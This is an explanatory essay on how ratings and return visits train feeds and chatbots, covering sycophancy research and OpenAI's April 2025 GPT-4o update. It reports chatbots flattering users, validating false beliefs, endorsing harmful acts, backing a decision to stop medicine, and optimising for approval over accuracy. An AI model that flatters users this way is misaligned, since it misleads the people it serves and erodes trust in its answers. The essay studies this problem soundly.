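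Using explicit rejections as a signal also seems to reduce hostility. Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as people clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used it to predict what each person would dislike. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% compared with a control group, and what Facebook calls viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. This is the closest real-world parallel to Milli and colleagues' simulation, and the results moved in the same direction. But the figures don't separate attacks on the user's own side from attacks on the other side, so we can't tell whether the same asymmetry appeared.

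### The Reels test

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys makes people more likely to keep using a platform, although several companies said privately that it could. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since presented results from surveys of Reels viewers, including an A/B test with over 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Social Media Today reports Meta's claim that its recommendations now match people's true interests more than 70% of the time, up from less than half before the surveys.

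These are Meta's own figures, and the company judged the system partly by the same kind of survey it had used for training. The rise in engagement shows that a platform can use survey answers without losing activity, but the results are much weaker evidence of a change in hostility. Violations of Meta's rules fell by 0.34%, but most angry political posts don't break any rules, and a furious video about the water company may match the woman's interests perfectly.

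Meta has also asked people about particular items to find out whether they intended to come back to the platform (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*). The answer is an approval signal meant to predict an attention signal, the return visit.

### Asking for posts in words

Platforms could avoid some of the problems with surveys by letting users say what they want at any time. *Meta's New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels (2023)* describes two buttons for this. Show More temporarily raises the ranking score of a video and others like it, and Show Less lowers it. But Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users use such controls. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Some people also use controls strategically, for instance by reporting posts to bury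 them for everyone else.

Some workshop participants hoped that language models would make controls more useful, though others doubted that people who don't use buttons would write out requests. Meta is now trying written controls on Facebook. Its October announcement, *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), introduces tools that let users describe what they want more or less of, with recommendations that change during the same session. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, points out that Facebook's ranking systems still choose the posts, so users can only influence their feeds. Meta combines the requests with the signals it already uses, and the announcement gives no results.

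Limited evidence suggests that interviewing people about what they want improves their feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation (2026)* describes an experiment that built feeds from such interviews. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When people instead stated their preferences through a structured manual process, the result was nearly an even split. In an interview or a written request, the woman could ask for news about the water company without the insults, which none of the buttons let her do, but she could also ask for more insults.

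## Why do ratings of chatbot answers reward agreement and flattery?

When the woman gives the chatbot a thumbs-up for praising her bakery plan, she wants the praise to be true. If people in her position rate agreement higher than criticism, training can amplify that preference. Researchers have looked for this preference in experiments and in the data that developers use for preference training.

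### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image, whether or not she has made a factual claim. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts her words but still validates her.

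The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three collections of prompts. The endorsement rate in the table is the share of clear verdicts that approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit disputes where voters found the poster in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
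| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

The paper gives the gap on advice questions as 48%. According to The Decoder, the individual models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate, so the 48% must also be in percentage points. On average, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

KIOS's *AI's a suck up* describes a Reddit user who had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. Reddit voters thought this was wrong, but a model called it perfectly reasonable. Another user had kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour just to see them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others suggested that the user was setting a boundary.

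The human rate for the Reddit disputes is zero because the researchers chose posts that voters had condemned. The rates exclude answers without a clear verdict, and on the advice questions the median model gave a clear verdict only 885 times. The models are also from around the time of GPT-4o, so newer ones may behave differently.

To help explain why chatbots take the user's side, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read an answer that either defended them or agreed with Reddit voters that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

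The table gives the difference between the affirming and disapproving conditions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
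| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

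People rated the affirming answers more highly even though those answers made them less likely to mend a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned the answers each person saw, so this is strong evidence that taking someone's side earns higher ratings. Friendliness doesn't explain the difference, because whether an answer sounded warm or machine-like had no significant effect on its rated quality in the first experiment.

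The last row of the table complicates the hypothesis, because a return visit is an attention signal and people said they were more willing to return to the affirming chatbot. If they did return more often, a chatbot trained on return visits could learn to flatter too. But intentions only roughly predict behaviour, and one conversation can't show whether people would tire of constant praise.

### Do people reward agreement or punish criticism?

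Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as mild approval. The higher ratings could therefore mean that people enjoy agreement, dislike criticism, or both. If people only dislike criticism, a chatbot trained on ratings could earn good ones by giving no opinion, without any flattery.

In a University of Michigan experiment described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 participants chose what to do in a hypothetical dilemma with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. A chatbot then supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made people more confident, but a challenge did not make them significantly less confident. People who were challenged thought the chatbot was more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and they were less interested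 in using it for similar conversations.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article by Lee (2026), describes a 2026 experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third, the default, was a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. The challenging chatbot led them to write longer replies and explain their thoughts in more depth, and they felt they had learned more.

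The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart take this as a sign that ordinary chatbots already validate their users. But people may just be content with any chatbot that doesn't challenge them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The result for learning shows that ratings depend on the question here too, as with the trust buttons. The validating chatbot would probably get higher ratings if a company asked users whether they had enjoyed a conversation, and the challenging one would if it asked how much they had learned. A thumbs-up doesn't specify a question, so each user decides what it means.

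### Why flattery can seem like good judgement

People tend to seek and believe favourable views of themselves, a tendency psychologists call self-enhancement. Cheng and colleagues partly attribute their results to it. People enjoy thinking of themselves as generous, honourable and morally good, and an affirming answer lets them do so without having to change anything.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three experiments, published as a preprint, that measured how sycophantic chatbots affect people's self-image. After talking to them, participants rated themselves further above average on several desirable traits. They also regarded these chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

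Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made the same mistake, often describing the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The woman thinks her bakery plan is sound, so to her, a chatbot that agrees has judged it correctly and one that disagrees has missed something. She may sincerely mean her thumbs-up as a rating of accuracy. Asking her to rate only accuracy might therefore not help much, unless she had some other way to check the answer.

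People reward some kinds of flattery more than others. In an experiment with 224 participants, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its position towards the user's. Shifting position made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and less trustworthy, but made a neutral one seem more so. Compliments may make the change of mind look like an attempt to please. If users' ratings follow their trust, training on those ratings could favour quiet agreement over gushing praise, and quiet agreement would be harder to notice.

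### How the claim about training data began

These experiments show what users reward, but much preference data comes from paid annotators. The best-known analysis of such data is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It first reports sycophancy in all five chatbots tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said she liked it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

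To test whether human judgements contributed to this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice with the others held constant. It used the reward model's preference formula, with the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$ in place of the difference in scores. The value of $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The statistical model predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

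Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which responses crowdworkers preferred. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, enough to raise an even chance to 56%. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses, so their choices rewarded both agreement and truth, which sometimes conflict.

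To create such conflicts on purpose, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one agreeing with the mistaken user and one explaining the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

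This test provides little evidence about vanity, however, because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. They also could not look anything up, and the agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who chose these responses may have believed them. Paid raters can therefore teach a chatbot to agree with users' mistakes even when the raters don't want flattery.

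Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the whole explanation.

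### How much do annotators prefer agreement?

Agreeing with someone is a fault only when she is wrong or her claim needs a qualification. If the woman is right that her town has no bakery, a chatbot that agrees is being accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* counted matching the user's beliefs as the same feature whether or not the agreement was appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases and uses "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement.

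Their first study examined three collections, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users of an open website, who compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, which was designed to represent diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, its judgements matched those of most human labellers 92% of the time.

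The table compares the preferred response with the rejected one. The margin is the first column of figures minus the third, in percentage points.

| Collection | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

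Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these margins weak, and conclude that they undermine the simple story in which annotators teach chatbots to flatter. The result depends heavily on what the user has claimed. Here are some of the margins for different kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
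| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers preferred agreement much more strongly for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, which suggests that they were partly rewarding accuracy. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged invalid moral claims, and more clearly preferred, by 7.7 points, those that challenged users' unsupported claims about themselves. Chatbot Arena users, by contrast, preferred agreement most strongly when the moral claim was invalid, although some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons.

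The margins look small partly because so many pairs are ties. When one response agreed more than the other, it won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the chatbot, since a 55% preference was enough in the earlier illustration of amplification. The researchers examined the labels but didn't train a model on them.

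The comparison also doesn't adjust for other differences between the responses. More agreeable responses may have been better written or more helpful, and in Chatbot Arena the two responses usually came from different models. These differences could make the preference for agreement itself look larger than it is.

A chatbot could become sycophantic even if annotators judge nearly every comparison sensibly. When many of the user claims in the training data are valid, the reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general, including when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

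### Does it matter who asked the question?

Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. The three collections give this some support. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests. On invalid moral claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points for the users and 3.4 for the crowdworkers.

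The results on stakes also fit the conjecture. As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People with something to lose may want reassurance, while workers who are role-playing may become more careful when a bad answer could do harm.

But over all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the users did. The collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so who did the rating is only one possible explanation for the difference. A better test would show the same two answers to the woman who asked about the bakery and to a stranger, and compare their choices.

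If the conjecture is right, "approval signal" covers two different kinds of feedback. The woman has a personal reason to prefer praise for her bakery plan, so her thumbs-up may reward the chatbot for making her feel right. An annotator has no stake in the matter, so their choice may instead reward the chatbot for sounding right. Both kinds of feedback can lead the chatbot to agree with a false belief.

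### Which real conversations get a thumbs-up?

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe form, the potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Mrinank Sharma led both this study and the 2023 one.

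The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't just a result of people giving more thumbs-ups when they talk about certain subjects, such as relationships.

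Many of the answers that users approved of agreed with them. In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as confirming a user's theory that others were persecuting him. Outright invention was rare. In other conversations, Claude passed judgement on people who weren't there, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users' approval of these answers resembles likes on hostile political posts, because the answers take the user's side against someone else. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

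Some of the approval probably had nothing to do with flattery. Users also asked for complete messages to send to partners and relatives, and they may have liked getting what they asked for. The ratings applied to whole conversations and came from people who chose to rate, who are not typical users. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average when they had acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgement, often because they expressed regret. One user said of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". Users can rate a response down for harm they notice during the conversation, but they tend to reward it when they don't notice the harm, and the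 woman would find out whether the bakery plan was any good only months after her thumbs-up.

Users' preference for such answers doesn't always reach the model. Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each. Choosing from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model therefore did little to discourage them, but the result suggests that it preferred them less strongly than users' thumbs-ups would imply, although the prompts were artificial.

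### Agreement without human ratings

Inappropriate agreement can also increase when no person rates anything. Developers increasingly use language models as judges during training, with written criteria called rubrics. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They asked the model Claude Opus to write rubrics for these values, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses to users that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

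The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with these rubrics. Training favoured responses that the judge scored above the average for the same prompt. They trained other copies with rubrics that emphasised the opposite of each value.

After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original rubrics for all 20 values. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. The largest difference, 6 points, was for supportiveness. But training with a judge that had no particular value to promote produced 37.9%, so most of the agreement did not depend on the rubric. The researchers had also picked the values to find an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, agreement was higher with the original rubrics for some values and lower for others.

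Their third study varied only the information a finished model was given about the user. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person who had supposedly written each message. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

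Giving the models a different person's profile made little difference, so they were not just reacting to having a profile. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, while a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when it came from someone else. The models agreed far more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement than with those who seemed open to it (34% versus 14% without a profile).

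These users were invented, but a small study of real users suggests a similar effect. Researchers at Penn State and MIT followed 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and report that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with her. A chatbot that has stored the woman's hopes for the bakery may therefore praise her plan more readily, even without further training on her ratings.

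Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement with the same messages ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, a far larger difference than the effect of any profile or rubric in the paper.

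## What happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company training a chatbot on its users' ratings and ending up with one that flattered them. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to quickly reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

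OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and a longer post-mortem on 2 May. Later that year, the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It mostly agrees with OpenAI's account, but it adds details that change how much of the sycophancy should be attributed to thumbs-up feedback.

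### What the model did

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying case, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), a Reddit user said ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* names Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, among the people who warned about the model. Both exchanges are anecdotes that users chose to publicise, so they show that the model could give such answers but not how often it did.

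In its post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The model was most likely agreeing with people who were already angry or upset, which would explain these effects even though they seem to conflict with the hypothesis, which attributes negativity to attention signals. If the woman with the bakery plan complains that her sister has betrayed her, a chatbot that takes her side will probably make her angrier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* makes a similar point about delusions, warning that sycophancy can foster feelings of persecution and jealousy.

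So a tendency to agree can produce cheerful or hostile answers, depending on what the user brings to the conversation. Likes in a political feed can similarly reward hostility that matches the reader's views. But OpenAI published no examples of the anger and no figures for how common it was, so outsiders can't tell whether the model only validated existing anger or also provoked it in calm users.

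### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For the April update, it prepared changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The motive was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

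Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company didn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight it gave each signal.

The two-response formula for reward-trained models shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. In logarithms, it is

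$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}.$$

A change in the base policy affects the first term on the right, and a change in the rewards affects the second. Either way, the effects add together on the logarithmic scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters 12% of the time under the old training recipe, which makes the left-hand side about −2. Three changes each add 1:

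| Changes included | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Any one | 27% |
| Any two | 50% |
| All three | 73% |

Engineers who tested each change separately would never see a flattery rate above 27%. It also makes little sense in this example to single out one change as the cause, because removing any one of the three would only reduce the rate from 73% to 50%, still far above its original level.

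The real changes were presumably unequal, and researchers could measure their contributions with an ablation, which means retraining the model with one ingredient left out. OpenAI published no ablation and called its explanation an "early assessment". (Meta's experiments with hearts come closer to isolating the effect of user reactions.)

OpenAI was less certain that memory had contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for user profiles make a role for memory more plausible, so some of the flattery could have come from information the chatbot had stored about its users rather than from the thumbs-up reward.

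### Why the review missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a release. Offline evaluations tested the model on prepared prompts, and safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Experts talked to the model to see whether it behaved well, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test.

The offline results for the April model looked good partly because none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and some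 AI experts were astonished that OpenAI still lacked one.

The A/B test looked good too. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses from one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. OpenAI released HH anyway. In its post-mortem, the company wrote that relying on the positive signals from users was "the wrong call".

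The two accounts differ about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, some people at the company had identified the problem by name before the release, and the failure was in the decision to release the update anyway.

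The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up through flattery would probably do well on the test. The test's side-by-side comparisons had a similar weakness, because users also chose the answer they liked.

### Was the thumbs-up to blame?

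OpenAI said in its first post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at the company examined what went into HH and found that the problem came from giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI claimed less in its post-mortem, where it said that several changes may have contributed. The reporters had access to people who took part, but they don't describe an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward. The employees may have had unpublished results, or may have drawn the inference in the post-mortem with more confidence.

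The model's history also complicates the explanation. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Already in March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

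If the thumbs-up reward was new in April, it can't explain the flattery in GG. In its post-mortem, OpenAI calls the reward an addition, which suggests it was new. But in its first post, OpenAI says it teaches its models by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as if this were its normal practice. Users' ratings may have influenced earlier versions in some other way, or the earlier flattery may have come from annotators, example answers or deliberate choices about personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the Model Behavior team had spent years making the chatbot warmer. The April incident doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but testing when sycophancy enters training can help.

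Attention signals also played a part in the incident. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures in its A/B tests, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. In choosing HH, OpenAI thus ran a small round of best-of-N selection, picking one of a handful of candidates partly for the approval it received and partly for the return visits.

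Approval and attention signals both favoured HH, a flattering model that users preferred and came back to more often. This result is awkward for the hypothesis, because return visits are an attention signal. It also agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people said they were more willing to return to an affirming chatbot, and adds evidence from users' actual behaviour.

The evidence is thin, however. OpenAI hasn't published how much the return visits differed. HH also differed from the other candidates in more than its flattery. Engineers had varied the recipes to improve science, coding and intuition, so people may have come back because HH was more useful. And as far as the public record shows, OpenAI used return visits to help select the model, but not as a reward during its training. A chatbot trained directly on return visits would be a much better test.

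Users preferred HH in the A/B test, but after its release they complained so loudly that OpenAI withdrew it. The people who complained online were not a random sample, and most users may have liked the new model or not noticed the change. People may also enjoy one flattering answer but tire of flattery after many. OpenAI hinted at this in its first post, where it said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short test of immediate reactions would miss such a change, but OpenAI released no data that could show whether it happened.

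The incident is good evidence that a large company can add an approval signal to training and soon after release a much more flattering chatbot. It suggests, but does not establish, that the approval signal caused the flattery. Other experiments support this mechanism well, and people inside the company also blamed the signal. But the update made several changes at once, and the previous version already flattered its users.

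### Attachment to GPT-4o

HH was the default for only a few days, but GG remained in use through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by the time of the investigation. The cases are a reason to take the harm seriously, but we can't tell from them how often flattery caused it, because the reporters were looking for such cases and had no comparison group.

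In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. After the release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. There is no published equivalent from the spring, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the change helped.

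OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that these users wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm.

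OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This probably understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it and subscribers had to select it over a newer default. Still, the figure isn't evidence that most users badly wanted it back.

People can be attached to an old model for reasons other than flattery. When OpenAI announced in late 2026 that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, people complained again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes comments praising its intelligence, writing and usefulness for cybersecurity research. One complaint about GPT-6 was that it summarised too much. People get used to a tool and dislike losing it, so protests over GPT-4o don't by themselves measure how attached users were to its flattery.

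### What OpenAI says it optimises now

After the incident, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy evaluations in its release process. It also said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests looked good, and that it might let volunteers try some models before release. In its first post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

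In August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. But it also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching return visits. In the April test, though, the daily return rate was higher for the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. If the woman comes back every evening because the chatbot admires her bakery plan, her visits don't show that its advice is good. Watching for longer might expose the problem, perhaps when the bakery fails, but only if she connects the failure with the advice.

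Commercial pressure to raise return visits also continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal gave staff a reason to value changes that increased daily use, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI trained its models on that measure.

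A court may soon examine the connection between flattery and attention. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports her allegation that the company concealed features that made ChatGPT extremely compliant and flattering in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. OpenAI has never published how strongly flattery affected use, but internal test results could show this if the case produces them.

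### Do newer models flatter less?

Developers' own measurements suggest that models became much less sycophantic during 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark listing, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (about 64% lower) and 4 for its reasoning version (about 72% lower). *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic's results on a set of tests called Petri, reports that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1.

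The two companies' percentages don't show whose models flatter less, because the tests and the starting models differ. Both sets of figures are second-hand reports of the companies' own tests of 2025 models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of 14 models is a useful outside check.

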